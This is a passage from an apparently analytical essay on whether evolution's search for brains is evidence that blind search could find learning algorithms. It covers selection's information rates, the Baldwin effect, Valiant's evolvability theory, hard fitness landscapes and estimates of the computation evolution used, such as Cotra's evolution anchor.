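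Dawkins's program instead started from one random string, made copies with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the phrase, and repeated the process. In one run he printed, it reached the phrase in 43 generations. He did not say how many copies it made per generation, but with 100 it would have tried 4,300 strings.

*There's plenty of time for evolution* (Wilf and Ewens, 2010) generalizes the point. Suppose that each round redraws all the wrong letters at random and keeps any that come out right. With an alphabet of K letters and a phrase of L letters, blind guessing needs about K^L attempts, but this procedure needs only about K log L rounds. For Dawkins's phrase, that is 27 × ln 28, or about 90 rounds. Doubling the phrase's length would square the number of possible strings, to about 10^80, but add only about 19 rounds.

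Both calculations assume that the target is fixed and that partial success earns credit. Dawkins called the target misleading because evolution has no distant goal. A search can also easily do without a target. Dawkins later described programs that bred spider webs and scored each web by the flies it caught. They produced a range of realistic webs, although nobody had specified one in advance.

Partial credit is much harder to do without. Even in the spider-web programs, a poor web earns some credit by catching a few flies. If Dawkins's program had rewarded only the finished phrase, every wrong string would have scored the same, and keeping the "best" copy would have been no better than picking one at random. Wilf and Ewens's model makes partial credit even easier to earn, because a letter counts as right whatever the other letters are, whereas a gene often helps only in combination with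 certain others. Their result counters the claim that evolution always needs an exponential number of trials, but it doesn't show whether a nervous system that learns can be reached through small steps that are each beneficial.

### Why brute force is not enough

Evolution had too few trials to do without such steps. Palermo (2020) quotes a rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that about 10^35 creatures lived during the search that led to humans. That is enough to try every string of about 116 bits, or 58 letters of DNA at two bits per letter. A typical gene has a thousand letters or more, and the human genome has three billion.

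Baum's figure could be badly wrong without affecting this conclusion, because each tenfold increase in the number of creatures adds only 3.3 bits. Going from 10^30 to 10^40 creatures raises the number of bits from 100 to 133.

The comparison understates brute force a little, since evolution did not have to find one particular genome. Many different sequences can do the same job, so the odds depend on the share of sequences that work. In 2001 Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak made trillions of proteins, each with a random stretch of 80 amino acids, and estimated that about one in 10^11 could bind ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Random sampling could easily find one such protein, but in 10^35 trials it could find only about three together in the same creature, and the roundworm *C. elegans* has about 20,000 genes.

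Brute force would fail even in an enormous universe. If we count all the 10^1000 planets per success in Shulman and Bostrom's pessimistic scenario as extra trials, luck could supply about 90 more such proteins, still far too few for a worm. Such a universe could, however, contain a planet where a few crucial and very improbable steps occurred by chance. So cumulative selection must account for nearly all of what evolution produced, but not necessarily every step.

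### How much information selection can add

Accumulation also has speed limits. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura argued that selection can add about one bit of information per generation to a population that doubles and is then cut back to its former size. Determining which half of the offspring survives is roughly like answering one yes-or-no question.

In *A Speed Limit for Evolution*, Worden (2022) defends a similar limit that he first published in 1995. He counts the information that shows up in bodies and behaviour. For instance, a species that goes from half blue eyes and half brown to all blue has gained one bit. If each pair of parents has N offspring on average, the long-run limit is about log₂(N/2) bits per generation, which is one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. All of the organism's traits share this limit, so the brain gets only part of it.

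The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model, a genome has G bits, each of them either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, and then the less fit half dies. MacKay found that the population gains up to about one bit per generation without sex, and can gain on the order of √G bits with it.

In a hypothetical population, each genome has 10,000 bits, and each bit starts out good with probability one half. The average individual has 5,000 good bits, with a standard deviation of 50. Removing the worse half of the offspring raises the average by about 0.8 standard deviations, or 40 good bits. Sex then reshuffles the survivors' genomes and restores most of the spread, so the next generation can gain nearly as much again. A large population gets almost all its bits right within about 250 generations.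 Without sex, copies of the best early genomes soon take over, and further progress depends on new mutations. At a gain of one good bit per generation, the remaining 5,000 bits take about 5,000 generations.

The two rates give very different estimates of how much selection could have changed the human brain over two million years, or about 80,000 generations. At one bit per generation, selection could have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, to all human traits combined. Worden concludes that the human brain contains very little new design information compared with what earlier mammals' brains already contained. But if the human genome holds about 10^8 bits of information, as Worden estimates, MacKay's rate is about 10,000 bits per generation, fast enough to rewrite the whole genome well within two million years.

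Worden thinks MacKay's additive fitness is absurd. A protein's fold is not a sum of contributions from its letters, a chain of chemical reactions stops if one enzyme fails, and an eye or a brain needs many parts that fit together. He suggests that fitness is more like a product, which falls to zero if any factor is zero.

This objection is partly right. MacKay's model uses only the ranking of individuals, and multiplying many factors that are each slightly above or below one gives the same ranking as adding their logarithms. So a product causes no trouble until some factor is close to zero. The additive model is reasonable for adjusting something that already works, such as body size or how fast a fly learns, where many genes each have a small effect. It is much worse for a new organ that does nothing until several parts are in place, and the first learning mechanism may have been more like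 such an organ.

Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, explain why the older limits were so strict. They measure information by how far selection shifts the outcome from what would have happened without it. If selection fixes n letters of DNA and leaves the others to chance, for example, it has added 2n bits. They prove that

information gained per generation ≤ k × N × C

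where N is the population size, C measures how much fitness varies, and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. If fitness differences are small, C is about V/(2 ln 2), where V is the variance of relative fitness. In a sexual population of 10,000 with a variance of 0.01, C is about 0.007 and the limit is about 144 bits per generation.

The one-bit limits came from models that left out chance, which in effect describe very strong selection. Hledík and colleagues show that strong selection gains as little as one bit per unit of C, while weak selection can gain up to N bits. Weak selection can also maintain information spread thinly across the genome. In one of their simulations, a population of 40 individuals with 1,000 gene positions maintained 88 bits, although each position had its better version only about two-thirds of the time.

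Even under the strictest limit, one bit per generation, 600 million years of animal evolution at one generation a year could add 600 million bits, about a tenth of what the human genome can hold. A brute-force search with one trial for every creature that ever lived would gain only 116 bits. These rates are all upper limits, and a population gains nothing if none of its variants is an improvement. Researchers use formal models such as Leslie Valiant's to study when selection can be expected to find improvements in a feasible number of generations.

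### The Baldwin effect

An animal that learns can try many behaviours in one lifetime. In 1896 the psychologist James Mark Baldwin and two other scientists independently suggested that learning could affect evolution even though offspring do not inherit what their parents learned. Animals that can learn a useful trait survive, and their descendants may later evolve to have it from birth.

The 20-bit example in the opening section simplifies the best-known model of this effect, from Hinton and Nowlan's *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987). In the original, each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections and one gene for each. A gene can be 1 (the connection is present), 0 (it is absent) or ? (a switch that the organism can set for itself). Only one of the 2^20 possible networks is useful. During its life, an organism tries up to 1,000 random settings of its switches and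 stops if it finds the useful network. The sooner it succeeds, the better its chance of becoming a parent, up to 20 times that of an organism that never succeeds.

Hinton and Nowlan started with 1,000 organisms in which, on average, half the genes were question marks and a quarter were wrong. Only about three of these organisms had no wrong genes, and the rest could never succeed. An organism with ten correct genes and ten question marks has 1,024 settings to try and a 62% chance of finding the right one in its lifetime. With nine question marks, the chance rises to 86%, and success usually comes sooner. Selection can therefore favour each extra correct gene. In a commentary on the paper, Conor Houghton describes this as giving value to a partial set of genes that would otherwise be useless.

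The learning population found the good network after producing far fewer than 2^20 organisms, while the same search without learning never found it. Even if an organism in the search without learning had been born with all 20 genes correct, mating with almost any other organism would have broken up the combination. In the learning population, the wrong genes largely disappeared, but many question marks remained. An organism with only a few switches left to set by learning finds the answer almost at once, so selection only weakly favors replacing the last question marks with correct genes.

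Learning reduced the number of organisms the search needed in this model, but not the number of trials. A thousand organisms with a thousand trials each can make a million trials in one generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Animals still benefit, because trying a behaviour takes far fewer resources than producing and raising another animal. A programmer who has to pay for the computation of every trial gains much less.

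Hinton and Nowlan called their example extreme, and it relies on some convenient assumptions. An organism has to recognise the good network when it finds it, so some way of telling success from failure must have evolved already. Nolfi and Floreano add that learning in the model is random guessing, that the environment never changes, that organisms learn the very task they are selected for, and that learning and mutation alter the same connections in the same way. They report that when Giles Mayley loosened the match between learning and mutation in 1997, the advantage of learning shrank, and in some cases learning did more harm than good. But they also describe an experiment in which learning helped despite a looser match. Simulated animals were selected for finding food, but during life they learned only to predict what they would sense next. They evolved to find food faster than animals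 that did not learn.

Learning can also slow evolution down. If fitness already rises smoothly towards a peak, selection can favor a slightly better genome over a slightly worse one. Learning lets the worse one catch up, which hides the difference. *The Baldwin effect under multi-peaked fitness landscapes* (2012) describes a model in which this kind of flexibility slowed evolution when fitness followed a bell curve and sped it up when fitness fell away more sharply. Hinton and Nowlan had acknowledged a similar limit, writing that the Baldwin effect is of little interest to biologists who believe natural landscapes already have gentle slopes.

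Mauro Santos, Eörs Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, went further and argued that the original problem was easier than it looked, because they found that standard population genetics can solve it easily without learning. This seems plausible, since a million combinations is not many for a species with millions of members. Their criticism undermines the claim that learning was essential in this example. But learning still creates a fitness slope where there was none, and that would matter more if the target needed 100 correct genes instead of 20.

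The Baldwin effect cannot explain the first learning algorithm, because it depends on existing learners. It may help explain how evolution improved on simple learners, or how it found inborn circuits that later learners built on. Hinton and Nowlan also suggested that growth could play the same role as learning, because a growing body also adjusts to its circumstances. This flexibility in growth is much older than nervous systems.

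### Whether evolution became less blind

Suppose a mutation lengthens an animal's leg bones. Blood vessels grow towards tissue that is short of oxygen, and muscles and nerves adjust to the new length, so the animal gets a longer leg that works. The biologists Marc Kirschner and John Gerhart call this facilitated variation. The mutation is as blind as any other, but the way the body grows makes it much more likely to be useful.

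Richard Watson, a computer scientist who studies evolution, thinks that evolution has learned to produce useful variation. In the opinion article *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) proposed that results linking evolution to learning theory might explain how organisms became better at evolving. Watson (2017) made a bolder claim for a general audience in *Intelligent design without a creator?*, writing that evolution may have started off blind, but after a couple of billion years of experience "it has got smarter".

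His example is an animal that would do better if it were taller. If its forelimbs and hindlimbs vary independently, it needs several mutations to grow taller, and an animal with only its front legs lengthened may be worse off. If the limbs vary together, one mutation can make a taller animal that still walks properly. Whether they vary together depends on connections between genes, which can also evolve.

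One objection is that natural selection "cannot favour structures for benefits they have not yet produced", as Kounios puts it. For example, a benefit to some future species cannot help a connection between limb genes spread now.

Watson's answer is that the connection can spread because it is useful now. Suppose the environment repeatedly favours animals whose four legs match, sometimes all long and sometimes all short. Whenever the favoured length changes, animals in which one mutation alters all four legs reach the new optimum sooner, and they pass on the connection. According to *Evolutionary Connectionism*, other researchers analysed a gene that controls the correlation between two traits. The correlation became positive if selection pushed both traits the same way, and negative if it pushed them in opposite directions. This closely resembles Hebb's rule, with connections between genes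 instead of neurons. The process works without foresight, and it helps in future only to the extent that the future resembles the past.

In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon produced a similar effect by evolving simulated electronic circuits to compute a logical function of four inputs, switching between two goals every 20 generations. Both goals required comparing the first two inputs with each other and the last two with each other, but they combined the results differently. The circuits evolved separate modules for the comparisons and could eventually adapt to each switch within a few generations. Circuits that evolved towards a single fixed goal usually had no such modules. However, Kashtan and Alon had chosen goals that divided neatly into shared parts, and modules would have been much less useful if the goals had shared none.

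Development can also become so specialised for past environments that it rarely produces anything suited to a new one. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *How Evolution Learns to Generalise*, compare this to over-fitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones. They found that conditions corresponding to known remedies for over-fitting, such as noise and a penalty on connections, helped simulated organisms produce useful variants in environments they had not encountered before. *Resolving the paradox of evolvability with learning theory* (2016) reports related simulations on rugged landscapes, which have many separate peaks. The evolved gene networks came to mirror how traits interacted in the landscape, and this helped the populations find new solutions.

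Evidence from living animals is more limited. In the most striking case in *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence*, researchers induced several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce a caste of very large "supersoldiers". This suggests that the ants had kept the ability for 45 to 60 million years without using it. But their ancestors had made supersoldiers, so the case is not evidence that evolution can prepare useful variants for a situation that no ancestor faced, as the stronger claim requires.

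Some biologists doubt that selection shaped these features at all. In 2007 the geneticist Michael Lynch argued that there was no compelling evidence that selection had promoted modularity or the ability to evolve, and that mutation and chance could account for much of the structure of genomes. According to *Quality Evolvability ES* (2021), a paper on evolutionary computation, it is still unclear whether the ability to evolve itself evolves and, if so, whether this is caused by selection or is a by-product of something else. The simulations show that selection could do what Watson describes under suitable conditions, but the mathematical similarity between evolution and learning cannot establish how often those conditions have occurred in nature, which is an empirical question.

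The newest version of the idea has the same gap. Frank (2026), in *Generalization as the great leap in evolvability*, starts from the discovery that very large neural networks often generalise better than smaller ones, contrary to what older theory predicted. Frank argues that because natural selection is also a learning algorithm, organisms with more complex gene regulation should be better at finding general solutions. That may be right, but engineers observed the effect in networks trained with gradients, so it needs to be tested separately in evolving populations.

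Adi Livnat questions whether mutation itself is blind, arguing that "genes used together are fused together". Genes active in the same cells tend to lie open and close to one another in the nucleus, so copying errors can join them more easily. Livnat and Papadimitriou (2016) offered this idea in *Evolution and Learning* as a response to Watson and Szathmáry. If it is correct, past selection influences which mutations occur as well as what they do. This is a minority view, and the process it describes still involves no foresight, because the joining depends on how the organism already uses its genes.

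### What the existence proof loses

If Watson is broadly right, the search that produced brains used good building blocks that earlier evolution had prepared. Evolution would still prove that blind search can find learning algorithms, because the preparation needed only undirected mutation and selection. But it would be much weaker evidence that a programmer could find them by picking a convenient encoding for neural networks, mutating them and waiting. Small changes to that encoding might nearly always break something, even though small changes to a genome would often produce a workable animal.

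The amount of search required would also be harder to estimate. A count that starts with the first neurons leaves out more than two billion years in which cells evolved the gene regulation that animal development relies on. It also leaves out any structure that the physical environment supplied. An estimate for repeating the search from scratch has to include that period. Leaving it out assumes that the search starts with an encoding as good as an early animal's, which someone would still have to supply.

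Some of the sceptics suggest that the ability to evolve was a by-product. If so, the programmer's task is no easier. Early animals may still have had an unusually good encoding, and there would be less reason to expect selection in a computer to produce one as good.

Engineers, however, do not have to evolve their encodings. Programming languages and neural network designs already let a short description specify a large and useful structure, and people can improve them deliberately. If these encodings are as good as the ones evolution used, little is lost by not evolving them. But the evidence that they are good enough has to come from experiments on computers.

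## What theory says evolution can find in feasible time

MacKay's rates describe how fast selection can add information to a population when improvements are available, but not which problems make improvements available. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant studied that question with tools from the mathematical theory of learning. Other researchers have used related tools to argue that some evolutionary searches cannot succeed in feasible time.

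They all use the same test. A search is feasible if the resources it needs grow polynomially with the problem size n, for example as n² or n³, and infeasible if those resources grow exponentially, for example as 2^n. For n = 100, n² is 10,000 and n³ is a million, but 2^n is about 10^30.

### Valiant's model

Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treats an organism as a circuit that responds to conditions. For example, a cell may have n proteins, each present (+1) or absent (−1), and in each situation it either makes one further protein (+1) or does not (−1). The ideal function f gives the best response to every combination. The genome encodes the actual response, r. If D(x) is how often situation x occurs, the performance of r is its correlation with f:

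Perf(r) = Σ f(x) · r(x) · D(x)

This is the share of situations where the response is right minus the share where it is wrong, so it ranges from −1 to 1.

In each generation, mutation produces at most a polynomial number of variants in n, and each variant is scored on a limited sample of situations. If some variants beat the current circuit by more than a small tolerance, one of them replaces it. If none does, a variant that is about as good may replace it, or the circuit stays as it is. Selection depends only on the overall scores, so it can't use information about which situations a variant got wrong.

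A class of ideal functions is evolvable if some encoding and some scheme of mutation make this process succeed for every function in the class. Success means that, from any starting circuit, the process almost certainly reaches a performance above 1 − ε within a polynomial number of generations. Here ε is the permitted error, and the number of generations may also grow polynomially in 1/ε.

### Conjunctions evolve and parities do not

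Suppose there are four proteins, x1 to x4, every combination is equally common, and the cell should make the new protein only when x1 and x4 are both present. Functions of this kind, which require everything on a list to be present, are called monotone conjunctions. A mutation can add a protein to the list, remove one, or swap one for another. Here is one path that selection could take:

| The cell makes the new protein when these are present | Share of right responses | Performance |
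|---|---|---|
| (no condition: it always makes it) | 1/4 | −0.5 |
| x2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | 5/8 | 0.25 |
| x1 and x3 | 3/4 | 0.5 |
| x1, x3 and x4 | 7/8 | 0.75 |
| x1 and x4 | 1 | 1 |

Each row is one mutation away from the previous row and scores higher. The first two steps add proteins unrelated to the target, which helps because the right response is usually to do nothing, so at first any extra condition is an improvement. Valiant proved that the same approach works for any number of proteins, n, when all combinations are equally common. There are 2^n possible lists but only about n² mutations to consider at each step, and the number of generations grows a little faster than n.

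The theorem is weaker than it sounds in two respects. First, a list of 30 proteins is complete in only about one situation in a billion, so a cell that never makes the new protein already performs almost perfectly. The score hardly reflects that one situation, even if it is a matter of life and death. Second, a polynomial number of experiences can still be enormous. Valiant's proof allows each variant about (n/ε)^6, which is 10^18 for 100 proteins and an error of 0.1. A later paper, *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010), shows that some mutation always improves performance by at least ε²/9, however many proteins there are. By my rough calculation, about a hundred million experiences per variant would then be enough, or a hundred each for a million organisms. The paper also shows that evolution can keep up with a target that moves by an amount on the order of ε² per generation.

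Parity functions behave differently. An odd parity is +1 when an odd number of the proteins in some subset are present. If the target is the parity of x1 and x4, then the parity of x1 alone is right exactly half the time, and so is the parity of x1, x3 and x4. Every parity except the target has a performance of exactly zero, so one that differs from the target by a single protein scores no better than any other wrong parity.

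A cleverer encoding does not help either. No circuit can have a correlation of 0.1 or more with more than 100 parities, and detecting a correlation that small takes roughly 100 experiences, so each experience can rule out about one parity. With 200 proteins there are about 10^60 parities. If each of the 10^35 creatures in Baum's estimate had a billion experiences, together they would rule out only about 10^44 parities.

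A learner that can examine individual cases avoids this problem, because each case gives one equation about which proteins belong to the subset, and a little over 200 cases are usually enough to solve for all 200. So an animal could in principle learn within its lifetime something that selection could never build into it directly. This depends on clean data, since nobody knows a fast method that works when some of the answers are wrong. Valiant grants that parities may look biologically unnatural, and replies that the theory predicts this.

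### Feldman's equivalence

In 2008 the computer scientist Vitaly Feldman showed that the classes of functions evolvable in Valiant's sense are exactly those that can be learned from correlational statistical queries. In such a query, the learner proposes a complete function and gets back only an estimate of its correlation with the target, accurate to within some small error. The learner isn't told which inputs the function got wrong.

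Evolution can do no better than this student, since fitness is an overall mark. More surprisingly, it can do as well. Feldman showed how to turn any learner of this kind into an evolutionary process in which the genome stores the results of earlier tests and mutation computes the next test from them.

This makes evolution look quite powerful, because most standard learning algorithms can work from statistics about many cases instead of individual cases. If the frequency of each situation is fixed and known, correlations supply all the statistics about the target that such an algorithm needs, so what it can learn can also evolve. But the equivalence holds for the best possible encoding and mutation scheme, and no biologist thinks real genomes use Feldman's construction. It shows what some system of heredity could achieve, which may be far more than ours can. The impossibility results hold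 for every encoding, so they don't have this limitation.

What evolution can find in feasible time depends on how fitness responds to errors. In *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions* (2011), Feldman proved that even conjunctions are not evolvable if the process has to work however often each situation occurs and each response counts only as right or wrong. If responses can be graded, and fitness depends on how far off they are, this obstacle disappears for conjunctions and for many functions that weigh several inputs. Many real responses are graded, such as how much of a protein a cell makes.

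### Building in stages

Brains are more complicated than a conjunction of proteins. Valiant's explanation is that evolution works in stages, a process he calls "evolvable target pursuit". Circuits that evolve for one purpose become inputs for the next stage, and complexity can build up without limit as long as each new layer is useful by itself.

Parities can also evolve in this way. Suppose the target is the parity of 100 particular proteins out of 200. If the environment first rewards the parity of two of them, selection has to find one pair among 19,900. The output of that circuit can then serve as an input, so if the environment next rewards the parity of three, there are only 198 proteins to try. Adding one protein at a time until all 100 are included requires trying about 35,000 variants in total. However, the environment has to reward 99 parities in a suitable order, and nothing in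 the theory makes that likely. Valiant calls the combination of environment and earlier results "serendipitous".

The existence of brains is therefore consistent with the result about parities, and suggests that evolution arrived at brains through a series of targets that were each within reach. The positive theorems don't explain brains, because nobody has proved that any realistic class of learning rules is evolvable. Such a proof would have to cover circuits whose responses depend on a long history of experience, and identify which simpler circuits were useful along the way.

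### Peaks that are too far to reach

A local peak is a genome that no single mutation can improve. *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution* (Kaznatcheev, 2019) showed that on some fitness landscapes a population takes an infeasible amount of time to reach one, even though it improves at every step. Biologists have often assumed that a population in a stable environment gets there soon.

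A long climb is easy to construct. Take three genes with two versions each, and let fitness rise by one at each step of this sequence:

000 → 001 → 011 → 010 → 110 → 111 → 101 → 100

The only peak is 100, which is one mutation away from 000. But a population that always takes the smallest available improvement visits all eight genotypes on the way. With 30 genes, the same pattern takes more than a billion steps. Real populations would soon find one of the shortcuts, so this landscape would not delay them for long.

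Kaznatcheev found that more intricate landscapes can also delay populations that evolve in a standard way, with each helpful mutation spreading before the next one arises. This can happen even on "semi-smooth" landscapes, which have a single peak and no pairs of mutations that are harmful separately but helpful together. On some rugged landscapes, where such pairs do occur, no evolutionary process can find even a local peak quickly, assuming that finding a local peak is not always an easy computational problem. Most computer scientists accept this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

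Such landscapes need not be very complicated. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) uses a popular model in which each gene's effect depends on K other genes. K = 2 is enough to produce landscapes where every upward path from some starting points is exponentially long. *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three* (2026) extends this work to landscapes in which the genes interact almost as simply as links in a chain.

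This does little to rule out the evolution of brains, because a brain can be useful without being at a fitness peak. Kaznatcheev points out that a population on a hard landscape can keep getting fitter almost indefinitely. The result does more to undermine the idea that the brain's learning algorithms must be close to the best available because evolution has had so long to work on them.

As Kaznatcheev says, it is an open empirical question how common hard landscapes are in nature. The main evidence so far is indirect. On hard landscapes the advantage of the next mutation has to shrink slowly, following a power law, and long-running experiments with bacteria have found a similar pattern. But an easy landscape with very many genes could probably also produce that pattern for tens of thousands of generations.

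A population can also fail because it never reaches the region where fitness starts to rise. Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues (2014), in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation*, found that evolving a new function often takes time exponential in the length of the DNA sequence, even if selection favours a broad region around the target. Suppose that fitness starts to rise once half of a 1,000-letter sequence is right. A random sequence gets about a quarter of its letters right, and only about one in 10^64 gets half. According to the same paper, the search can succeed in polynomial time if some process, such as gene duplication, keeps producing fresh copies of a sequence already close to the target. Evolution then depends heavily on what it has already made, as in Valiant's stages.

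### The claim that minds are intractable to find

Some cognitive scientists think people reason quickly because evolution gave them a toolbox of simple rules, such as "trust people who smile", that suit their surroundings. Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2019), in *Naturalism, tractability and the adaptive toolbox*, asked how hard it would be to find a good toolbox. In their model, each rule is an ordered list of cues and actions, and another list selects the rule to use. With 10 possible actions and 10 events that can serve as cues, there are about 4 × 10^45 toolboxes, and with 100 events there are about 3 × 10^198.

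A huge number of possibilities doesn't by itself make a search hard, as Dawkins's phrase shows. But Rich and colleagues also proved that finding a good toolbox is NP-hard. A fast method that worked for every environment could therefore also be used to quickly solve a large family of other problems, including many kinds of scheduling, for which nearly all experts believe no fast method exists. Finding a good toolbox stays hard even if a toolbox only has to succeed rarely to count as good, or if we know in advance that a good one exists. It also stays hard if the environment changes only one small detail at a time, because one small change can require rearranging the whole toolbox.

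In *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation*, Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues (2020) extended the result to two other theories of the mind. One holds that the mind consists entirely of specialised modules, and the other that it makes the best use of limited computing resources. They argue that in all three theories, thinking is easy only because evolution has done the difficult work. Mutation and selection are a form of randomized search, and randomness is not expected to make NP-hard problems tractable.

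Rich and colleagues also found that a classically rational mind, which works out the best action by calculation, is tractable to evolve, because one short program that searches through all the possible actions works for every environment. But an animal would take far too long to run that program, and the result shows only that the program is easy to write down, not that a series of helpful mutations leads to it. Still, the result matters for the evolution of learning, because one general procedure may be much easier to find than a complete set of habits tailored to the world. Rich and colleagues would bet that evolution did only part of the work and left minds to configure their own strategies.

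Some of the same researchers later made a much bolder claim, writing in *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) that they had formally proved that creating systems with human-like cognition is "intrinsically computationally intractable". In their version of the task, an engineer receives examples of situations and human responses to them, and must find a program of limited length that does somewhat better than choosing responses at random.

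The proof shows that a fast method for this task would also solve a known hard problem. In that problem, one is given a source of data and must determine whether a short program can predict it perfectly or no short program can do noticeably better than chance. An engineer with a fast method that worked on any data could solve this by running the method and checking whether the program it returned beat chance. Since the problem is hard, no such method can exist.

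### Hard in general, or hard in this case

The weak point is the phrase "on any data". *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) objects that the proof covers arbitrary data sources, while human behaviour is one highly structured source. For instance, a record of people's chess moves has to reflect the rules of chess. A method could fail on some artificial source, such as the output of a code designed to be unbreakable, and still succeed on human behaviour.

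Guerzhoy also shows that the same argument would rule out learning tasks that machines can already learn. Nothing in its mathematics is specific to human beings, so it would apply equally to recognising the photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection, which neural networks learned to do years ago. It would even apply to telling bright images from dark ones. I think this objection defeats the proof, although it does not show that human-like cognition is easy to learn, and Guerzhoy does not claim that it does.

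Rich and colleagues had already answered a similar objection in 2019. They agreed that the hard cases may never arise in practice, but argued that a theory of the mind should then specify which features of the world rule them out. That demand is reasonable, but it gives us no reason to believe that the task is intractable in our world.

The same distinction applies to evolution. An NP-hardness result covers a whole family of environments, but evolution took place in only one history of environments on one planet. Such a theorem can be true even though brains evolved, either because our world is one of the easier cases or because evolution was lucky.

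Rich and colleagues reject luck as an explanation. They argue that if a coin lands tails 100 times in a row, we should suspect the coin instead of marvelling at the streak. They suspect that the world is somehow "friendly" to evolution and to thinking. Their argument is persuasive for abilities that evolved many times, but less so for human intelligence, where an observation selection effect could keep us from seeing the failures.

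If evolution found minds easily because the world has structure that learners can exploit, engineers can use the same structure. Every successful search method has to exploit some structure, because no method is better than any other on average over all possible problems (a no-free-lunch theorem). But if evolution was lucky, its success gives engineers no reason to expect a similar search to succeed.

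## How much computation evolution used

A search can be feasible in Valiant's sense and still need more computation than anyone will ever have, so judging whether engineers could repeat evolution's search requires a numerical estimate of the computation it used. The usual method is to treat every animal that ever lived as a program that ran for one lifetime, and to add up the arithmetic a computer would need to rerun them all.

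The total computation evolution used is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation. A computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Confusing a yearly total with a rate per second makes an estimate wrong by a factor of about 30 million, the number of seconds in a year.

### Counting neurons

A program that imitates natural selection has to make variants, test them and choose among them. Copying a genome with a few errors takes very little computation, and so does comparing two scores. As Shulman and Bostrom point out, testing usually takes the most computation, and a test of intelligence probably has to let a simulated brain develop, learn and act. They therefore counted the neurons that a computer would have to simulate, and ignored the computation needed for choosing.

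The estimate starts with about 10^19 living insects and assigns each one 100,000 neurons, as many as a fruit fly has. This is deliberately generous, because many small insects may have only a few thousand. That gives 10^24 neurons, which is multiplied by ten to include all other animals, from tiny crustaceans to mammals, for a total of 10^25. Humans add very little to this total, because before agriculture there were fewer than ten million of them, with under 10^18 neurons altogether.

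Shulman and Bostrom then imagined a computer replaying a billion years of this activity in one year. Such a computer has to run 10^25 neurons a billion times faster than life, so its speed must be 10^34 times the cost of simulating one neuron for one second. That cost depends on how much detail the simulation includes:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
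|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 | 10^34 | 3 × 10^41 |
| Very simple model of each neuron | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Realistic electrical model (Hodgkin–Huxley) | 1.2 million | 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
| Detailed model with many compartments per neuron | 12 billion | 10^44 | 4 × 10^51 |

The total number of operations doesn't depend on how fast the replay runs. A computer with ten years to finish could be ten times slower than one with a single year.

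Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The top of the range agrees with their inputs, but the bottom should be about 10^34. A speed of 10^31 FLOP/s would allow only a thousandth of an operation per neuron per second, and even the most abstract models they mention need between one and ten.

This correction strengthens the paper's conclusion that a century of hardware progress would not be enough. When it was written, the fastest supercomputer, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOP/s, and ordinary computers were improving tenfold about every 6.7 years. A century at that pace adds 15 orders of magnitude and reaches 10^31 FLOP/s, which is just about enough for the printed low end but a thousand times too slow for the corrected one.

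The first and last rows differ by ten orders of magnitude only because they assume different amounts of computation to simulate a neuron. Learning depends on slow chemical changes at synapses. The model that needs the least computation treats whole groups of neurons as one unit, so it may leave out these changes, and with them the learning process that the search is supposed to find.

### Cotra's evolution anchor

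Cotra wanted to know how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI model, one that could change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The study compares this unknown quantity with several biological ones, which it calls anchors. The evolution anchor, the largest, is all the computation that animal nervous systems have performed since the first neurons:

length of time × computation per second = total

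Cotra dates the first nervous systems to about 600 million years ago, or 2 × 10^16 seconds, and rounds this to 10^16. She assumes that the typical animal since then resembled a nematode, or roundworm, such as *C. elegans*. About 10^21 nematodes are alive at any time, give or take a factor of ten. Cotra assumes that each worm performs 10,000 FLOP/s, slightly more than one operation per synapse per second. Together the worms perform 10^25 FLOP/s, which comes to 10^41 FLOP over 10^16 seconds.

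The estimate leaves out all larger animals. By Cotra's figures, the seven billion people alive in 2020 performed about 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, nearly as much as all the nematodes. But the human population was tiny for almost all of its history, while the number of very small animals has probably stayed about the same. Leaving out insects matters more. At the nematode's rate of about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, the 10^24 insect neurons that Shulman and Bostrom estimate would perform 3 × 10^25 FLOP/s, three times as much as the nematodes. Including them would raise the total to about 4 × 10^41 FLOP, which is a small change on this scale.

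Cotra's figure is close to the corrected low end of Shulman and Bostrom's range, but this is weak confirmation because both estimates depend on the assumption that simulating a neuron takes little computation. If every nematode neuron needed a Hodgkin–Huxley model, Cotra's method would give about 4 × 10^45 FLOP.

Cotra also treated the 10^41 figure as uncertain, and spread probability over many orders of magnitude around it, with a wider range below than above. Cotra estimated a roughly 90% chance that this much computation or less would be enough to train a transformative model with 2020 methods.

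### Limits from the Earth's energy supply

Computation takes energy, so the energy that reached the Earth sets an upper limit on how much computation evolution used. This limit can be estimated without counting animals. Ege Erdil, a forecaster, put it at about 10^45 FLOP in *Do anthropic considerations undercut the evolution anchor?*.

The calculation relies on Landauer's principle, a result in physics about the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. This minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out Erdil's steps:

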